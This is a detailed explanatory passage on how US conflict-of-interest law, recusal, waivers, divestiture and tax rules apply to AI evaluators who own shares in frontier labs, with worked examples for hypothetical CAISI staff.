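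Research on FDA drug advisory committees offers some support. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the companies' share prices. Committees may also dilute one member's bias. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that committees with conflicted members approved 70.0% of drugs, compared with 69.1% for those without. When the conflicts favoured the drug, committees approved 80%, but the FDA later approved 90% of the drugs in that group. Gaffney notes that the comparison doesn't check whether the committees and the FDA approved the same drugs.

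But share prices move little when investors already expect the result, and the research Gaffney describes found that committee votes rarely surprised them. Investors can't see an unreleased AI model, so an evaluator's findings may surprise them more. An evaluation team may also have only a few people, with one of them running the crucial test. Omar has little money at stake in a routine report, but he would lose $300,000 if he found something serious enough to stop a release and cut the share price by 10%. He therefore has the most incentive to overlook the most serious problems.

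Some people also expect former staff to be harsher on a lab than outsiders, because they know its weaknesses and many left over disagreements with it. Omar forfeited $5 million when he resigned, so a further loss of $30,000 would be 0.6% of what he had already given up. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI, so a 1% price change seems unlikely to silence someone like him.

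This is a good argument about particular people but a poor basis for a general rule. A researcher who left after all her equity had vested gave up none of it, so an employer can learn little from her resignation about how she would react to losing $30,000. Harshness can also be a bias. If Omar were too hard on his old lab because of a grudge, his shares might restrain him, but nobody could rely on the two biases cancelling out.

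The most practical objection to excluding shareholders is that it would waste scarce expertise. Cooper and Golec found that when Congress in effect excluded conflicted members from the drug committees, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval unexpectedly rose. The rule was meant to make the committees more independent, but it may have made them easier to persuade. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) also notes that people with industry ties may know the most, and sets out a way to estimate each member's skill separately from bias.

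The shortage is probably worse in AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a small pool of relevant experts, and so favours disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many frontier AI experts hold lab equity. It recommends that lead auditors own no direct equity in the company they audit and that other team members disclose what they own.

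Omar's expertise doesn't depend on his shares, though. If he sold 90% of them, a 1% fall in the price would cost him $3,000 instead of $30,000, and he would know just as much about the lab. His expertise is therefore a reason to hire him, but it is a reason to let him keep the shares only if he can't sell them or would refuse the job rather than sell. In that case, the evaluator could have him explain the lab's systems and propose tests, while a colleague without shares chooses which tests to run and writes the verdict. The colleague would also need to look for dangers that Omar hadn't mentioned.

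## Applying the US conflict test, recusal and waivers to lab shares

A private evaluator could have Omar explain his old lab's systems while a colleague without shares runs the tests. If they both worked at CAISI, Omar could be committing a crime by explaining the systems. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code applies to everyone in the executive branch, including part-time advisers. They may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know they have a financial interest in it and the matter will have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, counts giving advice as taking part.

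Prosecutors don't have to show that the shares changed anyone's judgement, so the mixed evidence on whether conflicts bias experts is no defence. An ethics officer reviewing Omar's position would look at what he and the people close to him own, what work CAISI wants him to do, and whether that work could affect the value of those holdings.

### Whose holdings count

Section 208 treats some other people's interests as the employee's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child and a general partner in a business. If Lena's husband owned shares in lab B, they would restrict her as much as her own would. Section 208 would not count shares belonging to her parents, adult children or an unmarried partner, although a separate impartiality rule covers other members of her household when a company is a party to the matter.

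If both spouses work in AI, one may need help from the other's employer to join an oversight body. Ethan Klein, who had worked at the AI data company Scale AI, was nominated as US chief technology officer in 2025. In an ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025), he said that his spouse worked for the satellite company Maxar and held no shares, RSUs or options in it, and that Maxar had agreed not to include equity in his spouse's future pay. A lab could make the same promise to an employee whose spouse joins CAISI, but it would probably have to offer a lot of cash instead.

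The interests of an employee's outside employer count too. While Lena was on unpaid leave, she could not work on anything that directly affected her lab's finances, even if she had sold every share. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* lets people on leave from universities work on general rules that affect the university only as one of a class, but has no such exception for researchers on leave from a company.

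The same rule applies to a company with which the employee is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about a future job. An evaluator who starts job talks with lab B has to stop testing B's models. This also complicates the advice to get any offer of rehiring in writing. A written promise would make Omar's move easier, but it would probably count as an arrangement about future employment and bar him from working on matters that affect his old lab for as long as it lasted.

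### Which work counts

A "particular matter" is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a rule for meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a change to safety rules for every employer in the country is not. A broad plan for health-care reform is also outside § 208, though any part of it that limits drug prices is covered because it focuses on drug companies.

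By that standard, a CAISI test of one lab's model is a particular matter, and so is a rule for companies that train frontier models. Advice on how AI might change employment across the economy is not, even though the labs would care about it.

The law also distinguishes matters that involve specific parties from those of general applicability. A testing agreement between CAISI and lab A involves specific parties, while a rule for all frontier developers is a matter of general applicability, even if the five companies it will affect are known. The limits on small holdings differ between the two types, and the one-year rule on former employers applies only to matters that involve specific parties.

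The regulation allows minor involvement. In one example, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating. She may still tell the investigators whether the agency has room to hire more staff, because that is a side issue. By analogy, a CAISI administrator with lab shares could book the meeting rooms for a test. Choosing the tasks, judging a result or commenting on the draft report would be substantial involvement. A single important act, such as approving the final report, can also be enough.

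Direct and active supervision of someone else's work also counts as participation. A team leader with shares in lab A therefore can't avoid the conflict by handing lab A's test to a deputy and checking the deputy's work. Someone else has to supervise that test from start to finish.

### When an effect is direct and predictable

An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the holding. It doesn't have to be immediate, but it can't depend on a string of speculative or unrelated events, or arise only through the general economy. An effect is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen.

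Under § 208, the size of the gain or loss does not affect whether Omar is disqualified. One argument for letting him keep his shares was that his expected loss from a routine bad report was only about $1,500. But an expected loss of $15 would also disqualify him unless an exemption applied. The small amount would help him only if he asked for a waiver.

Some financial ties to a former employer don't create a conflict under the test. The regulation gives the example of an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency who will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from Waste Management, a large company he once worked for. He may check whether the company complies with hazardous-waste rules without breaking § 208, because nothing suggests that his work will affect its ability to pay him. If he held shares instead, a heavy penalty could reduce their value.

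An evaluation is harder to classify than a penalty, because CAISI's tests usually lead to findings and advice. A test that confirms what a lab has already published may not affect its share price, but the ethics officer has to decide before anyone knows the result. If the test could reveal a danger serious enough to delay a release, there is a real possibility that the shares will lose value, so the safe course is to treat every test of lab A as affecting A's shares.

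### Vested shares, RSUs and options

Vested shares are the simplest case, since their owner gains or loses with the lab. A lock-up doesn't change that, because Lena would still own the shares and would be less able to get rid of them.

Unvested RSUs matter only if she still has a claim to them. A fall in the share price could cost her money on 18,000 units if she was on leave and they were still vesting, but not if she had resigned and forfeited them. RSUs that have met the employment condition but are waiting for a listing also count if she kept them when she left. For a tester at CAISI, these can create a worse conflict of interest than shares, because a damaging finding could delay the listing as well as lower the price.

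An option creates a financial interest because its holder can gain if the share price rises. This is true even when the exercise price is above the current share price, as long as the share price could rise above the exercise price before the option expires. In its 2026 opinion on outside pay, the Office of Legal Counsel saw no material difference between RSUs and certain options that vest with time alone. It relied on § 208 to stop an official from influencing the share price just before exercising an option, and on insider-trading law to stop improper purchases.

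### Exemptions for small holdings

OGE exempts small holdings that it considers unlikely to affect an employee's work. The limits below apply to the combined holdings of the employee, spouse and minor children.

| Matter | Limit for listed shares | Limit for private shares |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a lab whose shares the employee owns | $15,000 in total | No exemption |
| Test of one lab that affects the value of another | $25,000 in total across all affected companies | No exemption |
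| Rule or standard for a class of companies | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all those affected | No exemption |

The first limit rose from $5,000 to $15,000 in 2002 (Federal Register, 2002), and US prices have risen by more than 80% since then. OGE can change the limits by regulation, so a recruit should check its *Public Participation Opportunities* page for rule changes before relying on the limits.

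The limits are tiny compared with most lab researchers' holdings. At $83 a share, $15,000 buys 180 shares. Lena earned that many in less than a week, and she would have to dispose of 29,820 of her 30,000 shares to use the exemption. The exemption is more useful to someone who has already sold nearly everything, or whose spouse bought a few shares after the listing.

The exemption requires shares registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and traded on an exchange. Shares in Alphabet, SpaceX and, since November, Anthropic can meet that condition, but OpenAI's can't. An evaluator with $500 of OpenAI stock therefore isn't exempt when testing OpenAI's model, while a colleague with $14,000 of Alphabet stock may test Google DeepMind's. The smaller stake is unlikely to be more tempting, but the exemption's limits depend on market value, which is hard to establish for a private company.

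Even at a listed lab, an employee shouldn't assume that $10,000 worth of RSUs or options is exempt. The regulation defines a security as common or preferred stock, various kinds of bond, or a limited partnership interest, and doesn't list RSUs or options.

A holding's value can also rise above the exemption's limit. Someone who bought 74 SpaceX shares at the offer price of $135 would have had $9,990 of stock. When the price reached $225, those shares were worth $16,650, and the owner would have had to stop working on any test of xAI's models. The regulation suggests a standing order with a broker to sell any shares above the limit. Klein promised to monitor the value of any holdings for which he relied on the exemption, and to recuse himself if it exceeded the limit.

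Holdings in diversified mutual funds are exempt at any size. Lena could put $2 million into a fund that tracks the whole stock market and still test the models of the labs in it. Holdings in funds that concentrate on one industry are exempt only up to $50,000, counting all the funds the employee and spouse own in that industry. A technology fund is therefore a poor place to put the proceeds of lab shares.

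### The one-year rule on former employers

A researcher with no shares may still have to stay out of matters involving a former lab for a time. Under § 2635.502 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, employees should not work on a matter in which an employer they left within the past year is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. Klein's ethics agreement applies the rule to Scale AI, the investment bank Lazard and Stanford University for a year after each resignation.

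The year starts when the researcher stops working for the lab, not when the government job begins. If Lena spent eight months at a university first, she would have four months left when she joined CAISI. If she were on leave from the lab, the year would not have started. For someone who goes straight from a lab to a two-year government post, the rule covers the first half. If the lab had specially accelerated a researcher's vesting, the two-year bar for extraordinary payments would also apply.

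An agency can let the employee take part anyway if the government's need for that person outweighs the doubts about impartiality. The agency considers how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee would have and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. CAISI could make a reasonable case for letting a former employee of lab A explain an unusual safety system that nobody else on the team understands. But this permission covers only the impartiality rule, so giving the explanation could break § 208 if the employee still owned a disqualifying number of shares in A.

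### Three tasks for an evaluator with shares in lab A

Suppose Lena has joined CAISI straight from lab A, which is publicly traded, and still has 30,000 of its shares. Her manager wants her to test lab A's new model, test a model from rival lab B, and help draft a safety standard for all frontier labs.

Testing A's model is the clearest conflict. She has to stay out of it because A is a party, a serious finding could lower A's share price, and her $2.49 million stake is 166 times the limit. Even if she sold all her shares on her first day, the one-year rule would still apply.

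Whether Lena may test B's model depends on how closely B's fortunes are tied to A's. In one of the regulation's examples, a Food and Drug Administration advisory committee is reviewing Alpha's new lung cancer drug, and one member owns $20,000 of stock in Mega, which makes the only similar drug. Approval would reduce Mega's sales. The member may take part only because the stake is below the $25,000 limit for companies that are affected but aren't parties to the matter. A member with a stake in Mega as large as Lena's would have had to recuse.

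A setback at one AI lab is less certain to benefit a particular rival. If a bad finding delayed B's model, some customers might switch to A, but others might choose C or D, or wait. An ethics officer could reasonably conclude that a routine measurement of B's coding ability has no direct effect on A. That conclusion would be much harder to defend if A and B were bidding for the same large contract and the test could eliminate B from the bidding. Lena may do the routine test under a narrow reading of § 208, but she may do neither test under a broad reading, which treats every test of a close rival as affecting A.

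The standard has no parties, so the one-year rule doesn't apply. It is still a particular matter, because it focuses on a handful of companies. Whether it has a direct effect depends on how it will be used. If labs are free to ignore it, the cost to A may be speculative. If federal agencies plan to buy only models that meet it, each extra test it requires could cost A money or sales. Lena's stake is about 100 times the $25,000 limit for a single company, so she shouldn't help write a standard that agencies will use this way. She would have a conflict even though the standard would burden every lab equally, because she would still lose money on her shares.

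The table shows how the answers change with Lena's holding. It assumes that the standard would impose real costs and that she has no other lab shares.

| Lena's position | Test A's model | Test B's model | Draft the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.49 million of listed A shares, just left A | No | Only under the narrow reading | No |
| $14,000 of listed A shares, just left A | Not for a year | Yes | Yes |
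| $14,000 of private A shares, left A two years ago | No | Only under the narrow reading | No |
| No shares, just left A | Not for a year | Yes | Yes |
| No shares, left A two years ago | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of CAISI's work is open to her in every row. She could build general testing software, study how models behave when they detect that they are being evaluated, or train colleagues in methods that no particular lab owns. She could safely answer a general question such as "How would you test a model for hidden goals?" She would have to be careful with questions that sound general but are requests for advice on a specific test, such as "What would you try on A's new model next week?"

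### Writing and policing a recusal

Recusal can be informal. The regulation gives the example of an Education Department employee who arrives at a meeting and finds that it concerns a contractor her spouse works for. She leaves and tells her supervisor why. She doesn't have to put anything in writing unless an ethics official, her supervisor, her agency's rules or an ethics agreement requires it.

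People whose jobs need Senate confirmation sign ethics agreements before they start. OGE's drafting guide has standard paragraphs for these agreements, and Klein's letter is an example of one. It states the § 208 rule, lists the people whose interests count as his, names the former employers he must avoid and gives the length of each restriction. It also requires his investment manager to get his approval before buying most assets, so that he can't acquire a new conflict without knowing.

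An ordinary CAISI evaluator wouldn't normally sign such an agreement, but could use its structure for a one-page recusal. Lena's might state that she owns 30,000 shares in lab A and will take no part in any matter that would directly and predictably affect A's finances. It should specify that at CAISI she won't choose tasks for tests of A's models, review drafts, give informal advice or supervise colleagues who do these things. It could also name the official who will decide each case involving tests of rival labs. The recusal should end on a stated date or after a stated event, such as when she has sold her last share and any time left under the one-year rule has passed.

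Lena's promise to recuse herself isn't enough if her colleagues keep sending her work the recusal covers. OGE's *Ethics Onboarding Checklist for PAS Employees* (2024), written for Senate-confirmed officials, tells ethics staff to explain recusal duties to new arrivals and then deal with compliance and screening. In a screening arrangement, someone else looks at incoming work first and diverts anything on the recusal list. At CAISI, the screener would also have to control access to shared folders, chat channels and test results, so that Lena couldn't read or comment on the draft report on A's model.

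People on a small team will still talk about their work. If Lena overheard at lunch that A's model had failed a test, she wouldn't break § 208, because she would have done nothing in her official role. She might break it if she offered an explanation for the failure. If she sold her shares in A the next day, that could be insider trading.

Klein had to attend an ethics briefing within 15 days of his appointment and certify within 90 days of confirmation that he had kept to his ethics agreement. He couldn't change the agreement without approval from his agency and OGE, and OGE published it. A reporter who learned that he had met with Scale AI during his first year could check the meeting against the agreement. The public normally has no such document for a mid-level evaluator, so enforcement depends mostly on the evaluator's honesty and on colleagues noticing violations.

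Violating § 208 can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful, but prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a research service that tracks federal prosecutions, lists two for fiscal 2026 beside its copy of the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). The low number gives outsiders little reassurance, because it could mean that most officials comply, that agencies handle most breaches through discipline, or that nobody finds out about them.

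CAISI could make its recusals easier to check by keeping a log of who worked on each test and who recused themselves. When it publishes a result, it could state that nobody on the team had a financial interest in the lab or in any of the rivals it lists by name. The statement would not reveal anyone's personal finances, and an inspector could check it against the log and staff disclosure forms.

### What recusal costs a team of ten

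A recusal that is easy for one person can leave a small office short of staff. In a hypothetical CAISI team of ten evaluators, three own shares in lab A, two in lab B and one in lab C, all above the limits, and the other four own none. Each test takes 40 person-weeks, and the team tests the three labs one after another.

| Test | Nobody recused | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
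| Lab A | 10 people, 4 weeks | 7 people, 5.7 weeks | 4 people, 10 weeks |
| Lab B | 10 people, 4 weeks | 8 people, 5 weeks | 4 people, 10 weeks |
| Lab C | 10 people, 4 weeks | 9 people, 4.4 weeks | 4 people, 10 weeks |
| All three | 12 weeks | About 15 weeks | 30 weeks |

Under the narrow reading, only the people with shares in the tested lab step aside, and the team loses about three weeks. Under the broad reading, which treats every test as affecting the value of rival labs, all six shareholders must sit out every test. The remaining four need 30 weeks, by which time the labs may have released the models and moved on to new ones. If a lab gave CAISI six weeks with a model before release, the team could finish testing it on time under the narrow reading but would be less than two-thirds done under the broad reading.

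The table also treats all ten people as interchangeable, but the three with shares in A may be the only ones who know how A trains its models, so losing them could harm the test more than losing three others. The one-year rule may exclude more people. If one of the four without shares left A six months ago, six people can test A under the narrow reading and three under the broad one.

A manager with a deadline will favour the narrow reading, but the evaluator risks prosecution if a court later disagrees. She should ask an ethics official for written advice before starting. Under the *Standards of Ethical Conduct*, following that advice in good faith protects her from discipline if she disclosed all the relevant facts. Prosecutors could still charge her under § 208, though they may take her reliance on the advice into account.

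Selling shares helps far more than careful scheduling. If all three labs were listed and each of the six shareholders cut their lab holdings to $15,000, § 208 would allow all ten people to work on every test under either reading. If C were private, its shareholder would still be barred from C's test and, under the broad reading, from the other two. That one person, with an unsellable stake of a few thousand dollars, could then limit the team's work more than the five colleagues with listed shares combined.

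CAISI could also consider these numbers when recruiting. A fourth hire with shares in A couldn't join the team that tests A, but might be very useful if CAISI had too few people to test B and its ethics officials had accepted the narrow reading in writing.

### Who can grant a waiver

When recusal would be too disruptive and the employee can't or won't sell the shares, the government can waive the conflict. The official responsible for appointing the employee decides, so a CAISI evaluator would need a waiver from within the Commerce Department. Neither CAISI's technical staff nor the evaluator's former lab has a say.

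To grant a waiver, the official must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* requires the employee to first disclose the interest and the matter in full. The waiver should be in writing and issued before the employee does the work. It should describe the interest, the matter and the employee's role, and set any limits. The agency should consult the Office of Government Ethics when it can, and send it a copy of the waiver.

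The finding depends on the size of the holding, its share of the employee's wealth, how much the employee could influence the outcome, how sensitive the matter is and how much the agency needs that particular person. Part-time advisers on federal advisory committees can get a different waiver if the official finds that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. This waiver is easier to justify for a rare expert with a large holding, but it doesn't cover a full-time evaluator.

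A waiver can be limited to one employee and one case. Ethics officials use a Justice Department model form to request permission for a named employee to work on a specific case despite a financial interest in a party. For CAISI, the equivalent would be permission for Lena to work on one test of one model.

Lena would have trouble getting a waiver. If her $2.49 million of A shares made up 83% of a $3 million fortune, an official could hardly call them insubstantial for a test of A. If she had sold all but 500 shares, the remaining $41,500 would be about 1.4% of the same fortune. That amount is well above the exemption limit, but an official could reasonably approve a waiver for a test of B. The comparison with total wealth favours rich applicants. A researcher with $41,500 of shares and $10,000 in the bank would have a much weaker case than Lena with her 500 shares, though both would lose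 the same amount if the price fell.

A temporary waiver could deal with a lock-up. It might let Lena work on tests of B and C until she can sell, keep her out of tests of A throughout, and require a colleague without shares to approve any finding that could stop a release. She would still have the incentive, but it would have a known end date and someone would be checking her work.

### David Sacks's waivers

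The best-known waivers for AI holdings went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist whose government role was much more senior than an evaluator's. He became President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto in 2025 while continuing to work in private industry. Although he was an unpaid special government employee, § 208 still applied to him.

In March 2025 the White House gave him two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. In them, it stated that he had sold or was selling most of his assets in both fields, and that his remaining holdings were "not so substantial" as to influence his government service, according to a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). That finding is the White House's legal defence of the arrangement and follows the wording of the statute.

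Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, according to a government memo cited in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Both descriptions can be accurate, because someone can sell most of a portfolio by value and still have hundreds of small stakes. Venture capital firms mainly own shares in private companies, which the exemptions for small holdings don't cover. So Sacks would have had to get a waiver, sell, or recuse himself for any private stake that his work directly affected, however little it was worth. Recusal would have been almost useless for an adviser whose job was to shape policy for the whole industry.

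Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous and objective analysis. She also told NPR (2025) that a waiver this broad was "like a presidential pardon in advance" because it allowed Sacks to do things that would normally be crimes. Sacks rejected the criticism on his podcast, saying that he had divested holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

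Clark's comparison fairly describes what a waiver does. Every valid § 208 waiver, even one for a junior scientist with $20,000 of stock, permits something that would otherwise be a crime. Her stronger objection is that this waiver is too broad and poorly reasoned. Sacks's reply about how much he sold doesn't fully answer that objection, because the legal test concerns what he kept.

Outsiders couldn't easily settle the argument because they didn't have the figures. A letter to OGE, published by the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody could verify the facts in the crypto waiver. OGE was also a weaker outside check than usual, because the president had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver appeared, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*.

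Senators also questioned whether Sacks still qualified as a special government employee. A September letter released by Senator Warren's office (2025) argued that these employees have more flexible rules because they are meant to serve only briefly. Any day they do more than trivial work counts towards the 130-day limit, even if they are unpaid. Losing the status would not have automatically cancelled a § 208 waiver, but it would have subjected Sacks to stricter rules on outside pay.

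According to The Lever, the crypto waiver covered only matters of general applicability, such as rules for the digital asset industry. It did not clear Sacks to decide a case involving one company in which he had invested. A CAISI evaluator would need a waiver that covered work on individual companies, because most of the job is testing one company's model at a time. The effect of a test on that company is easier to foresee than the effect of an industry-wide policy, so the evaluator's holding would have to be much smaller, or the role more limited, to justify the same finding.

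CAISI could also avoid the dispute over hidden figures by publishing, with each evaluator's waiver, the number of shares, their approximate value, a broad range for the percentage of the evaluator's wealth they represent, and the tests that the waiver covers. Some researchers would dislike this disclosure, but they could sell their shares instead if the lab allowed it and they could find a buyer.

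## Selling lab shares before or after taking office

Lena could avoid needing a waiver by selling her shares. If her old lab is publicly traded and she isn't under a lock-up, she can do that in an afternoon. If the lab is private, she has to find a buyer the lab will accept, and may still be looking months after she starts work. The date of the sale also affects how much tax she owes and whether she profits if the shares rise while she is in office.

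### Selling shares in a private lab

Suppose Omar's lab is still private when he accepts a job at CAISI, and he wants to sell his 60,000 vested shares for about $50 each. He first has to check whether the lab's bylaws or his share agreement require the lab's consent to a sale or give it a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares at the price an outside buyer has offered. A sale without the required consent may be void.

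A tender offer is the easiest way to sell, because the company has already consented and set a price. But Omar can't choose the date, and the next offer may be a year away. If that offer capped each seller at $2 million, he would still have 20,000 shares. Even 20 shares would be too many for him to work on a test of his old lab, because the exemptions for small holdings don't cover private shares.

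Otherwise he needs a private buyer, such as a wealthy individual or a fund that specialises in second-hand shares. Outsiders buy lab shares before a listing. In *Periodic Transaction Report*, McClain (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, disclosed a spouse's purchase of $100,001 to $250,000 of private xAI stock on 15 December 2025. The filing doesn't include the seller's name or a price per share, so it would not have helped other shareholders value their own shares.

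The buyer will probably start from the price in the last funding round and ask for a discount. Staff usually own common shares, which rank behind investors' preferred shares if the company does badly, and the buyer may find them hard to resell. A seller with a legal deadline also has little bargaining power, especially if the deadline is public. A 15% discount would cut Omar's $3 million to $2.55 million.

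US officials commonly get 90 days to divest. If Omar took five weeks to find a buyer, the lab took 30 days to decide whether to match the price, and the paperwork took three more weeks, he would complete the sale on day 86. If the lab then refused consent, he would have to start again with four days left.

The sale can also create an ethics problem. Once Omar has started the job, asking the lab to consent to the sale means asking a favour of a company he may oversee. If the lab bought his shares at $60 when other buyers were offering $50, it would in effect be giving him $600,000. An outside buyer who wanted influence at CAISI could do the same. A tender open to all former staff at one price avoids most of this risk. For a private deal, Omar should get an independent valuation and tell his ethics official who the buyer is.

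Some people own lab shares indirectly, through a partnership or a company set up to hold them. They sell their interest in that entity, and may need its manager's consent as well as the lab's. Others sign forward contracts, taking the money now and promising to deliver the shares after the lab goes public. This may not end the conflict of interest, because the seller still owns the shares and might have to repay the buyer if the lab blocked the transfer.

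### After a listing

If the lab is large and listed, Omar could sell his 60,000 shares without noticeably moving the price, and an anonymous buyer on an exchange can't do him a favour.

He might still have to wait for a lock-up to end. Under Anthropic's lock-up, a former employee with 30,000 shares would still own 16,500 after selling the 10% allowed on the first day of trading and the 35% allowed after the annual results. An agency that hired that person as an evaluator in December 2026 would have to extend the usual 90 days for selling and keep them away from affected work in the meantime.

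An evaluator who has seen unpublished test results also has to avoid insider trading, which is illegal for private shares as well as listed ones. Before she starts, Lena could give a broker written instructions to sell fixed numbers of shares on fixed dates. US securities rules protect such a plan if she adopts it in good faith and without inside information. Someone who isn't a director or officer of the company normally has to wait 30 days before the first sale. Once the plan is in place, Lena can't delay a sale to take advantage of a good result she knows is coming.

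Listing also makes shares easier to buy. *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026) reported that the Army's under secretary, Michael Obadal, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock on the day it listed. SpaceX does billions of dollars of business with the Defense Department, though it has no contracts with the Army. An Army spokesman replied that Obadal had used an ordinary online brokerage, as any member of the public could. That shows he got no special access to the shares, but such a purchase can still create a conflict. A holding that small may well fall under the exemption for listed shares, but an agency that makes recruits sell their lab stock should also have a rule about buying it back.

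### Donations, trusts and recusal

Only some alternatives to a sale remove the financial conflict. The table assumes that Lena has no other claim on the lab, such as units that are still vesting.

| What Lena does with her shares | Is the conflict gone? |
|---|---|
| Sells them | Yes, once the sale is complete |
| Gives them to an independent charity | Yes, once the gift is final |
| Gives them to a foundation of which she is a trustee | No |
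| Puts them in a blind trust | Only after the trustee has sold them |
| Keeps them and recuses herself | No, but she stays out of the affected work |

Giving the shares to a charity removes Lena's stake as completely as selling them, and she owes no capital gains tax. This suits people who already meant to give the money away. For anyone else it is very expensive, even after the tax deduction. US taxpayers can generally deduct gifts of appreciated shares only up to 30% of their income each year, and can carry the excess forward for five years. On a government salary of $180,000, Lena could deduct about $324,000 over six years, even if the shares she gave away were worth $3 million.

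Giving the shares to her own foundation wouldn't help, because § 208 treats an organisation's interests as hers if she is its trustee, director or officer. Giving them to her husband or a minor child wouldn't help either, because § 208 also treats their interests as hers.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what it buys or sells. But Lena would know she had put in 30,000 lab shares. Under the US rules for qualified blind trusts, the original assets still count as her financial interest until the trustee tells her it has sold them or that they are worth less than $1,000. The Office of Government Ethics must also approve the trust, and private shares are awkward to put in one because their sale is restricted. A blind trust is more useful for a large, mixed fortune that someone will keep reinvesting than for a single block of lab stock.

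Recusal costs Lena the least and may be her only option during a lock-up, but she keeps her stake. Even after she sells her shares, the one-year rule on former employers still applies.

### How a certificate of divestiture works

An early employee may have paid very little for shares that are now worth millions, so selling them can mean a large tax bill. Section 1043 of the US tax code lets some officials postpone the tax. An official who has to sell because of a conflict of interest can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, sell the shares, and put the proceeds into one of a few permitted types of investment.

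Executive branch employees and judges can get the certificate, according to the edition of the law published by the Government Publishing Office (2015). It also covers spouses and minor or dependent children whose holdings count as the official's own. The law excludes special government employees, so David Sacks could not have used a certificate for the holdings he sold while he had that status. Staff at private evaluators don't qualify either, even if their employer makes them sell for the same reason.

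The detailed rules, reproduced on the regulations site CustomsMobile, require the official to get the certificate before selling. In one example, a nominee for a Defense Department job sells a contractor's stock right after her confirmation hearing because senators told her to. She applies for a certificate after taking office and is refused. A recruit who sells everything the week before starting at CAISI would also lose the tax deferral.

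To apply, the employee sends the agency's ethics official a written request that identifies the property, explains how she acquired it and confirms that she has agreed to sell it. The ethics official adds a financial disclosure and an opinion on why the sale is reasonably necessary, then forwards everything to the Office of Government Ethics. Applying doesn't extend the deadline for selling, so an employee who waits until day 80 of 90 to apply may have to choose between missing the deadline and losing the tax benefit.

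Lena must also agree to sell all the property that creates the conflict, except anything an exemption covers. She could keep $15,000 of listed lab shares and get a certificate for the rest. If a price rise later pushed her above the limit again, she couldn't get another certificate for the excess. A researcher on unpaid leave could have more trouble, because units still vesting would keep recreating the conflict.

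Holders of private shares can qualify for a certificate of divestiture. The Office of Government Ethics' *Certificate of Divestiture* (2020) covered 2,498,496 shares that Jared Kushner, then a White House official, held in Quadro Partners, a private company. The office withdrew it four months later at Kushner's request, and the document gives no reason. A certificate determines the tax treatment of a sale, but the holder still has to find a buyer.

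Certificates of divestiture go to ordinary staff as well as famous appointees. The Office of Government Ethics lists one issued in 2024 to Paul Christiano of the Commerce Department. He is almost certainly the former OpenAI researcher who that year became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The list doesn't show what he sold.

### The tax on a $3 million sale

Suppose Priya, an early employee, bought shares in her lab for $100,000 and sells them for $3 million after joining CAISI. The top federal rate is 23.8%, which combines a 20% capital gains tax and a 3.8% tax on investment income. Without a certificate of divestiture, she would owe about $690,000 in federal tax on her $2.9 million gain, plus state tax.

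With a certificate, she can postpone the whole amount if she puts the $3 million into US government debt or diversified funds, including exchange-traded ones, within 60 days of the sale. A fund that tracks the whole stock market should qualify, but a fund of AI companies would not.

If Priya reinvests only part of the money, she pays tax on the gain only to the extent that the sale price exceeds the cost of the new investments, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 1043 Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*. If she kept $500,000 for a house and reinvested $2.5 million, she would owe 23.8% of $500,000, or $119,000, and would postpone the other $571,000 in tax.

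The tax is deferred until Priya sells the new investments. Under the law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, the untaxed gain reduces her basis in them, which is the amount subtracted from a sale price to work out the gain. Her fund cost $3 million, but her basis in it is only $0.1 million. If she later sold it for $3.3 million, she would owe about $762,000 in tax on a gain of $3.2 million. Of that tax, $690,000 is the deferred amount and the rest is tax on the fund's growth.

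So the certificate is worth much less to her than the $690,000 in tax it postpones. She gains what that money earns while it stays invested. At a 5% annual return, that is about $54,000 after tax if she sells the fund after two years, and $331,000 if she sells after ten. If she still owned the fund when she died, her heirs would normally owe no income tax on the gain.

### Shares received as pay

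Most lab researchers got their shares as pay, which makes a certificate of divestiture less useful. The United States taxes RSU shares as ordinary income when they are delivered, so their basis is their value on that day, and only a later rise in value is a capital gain.

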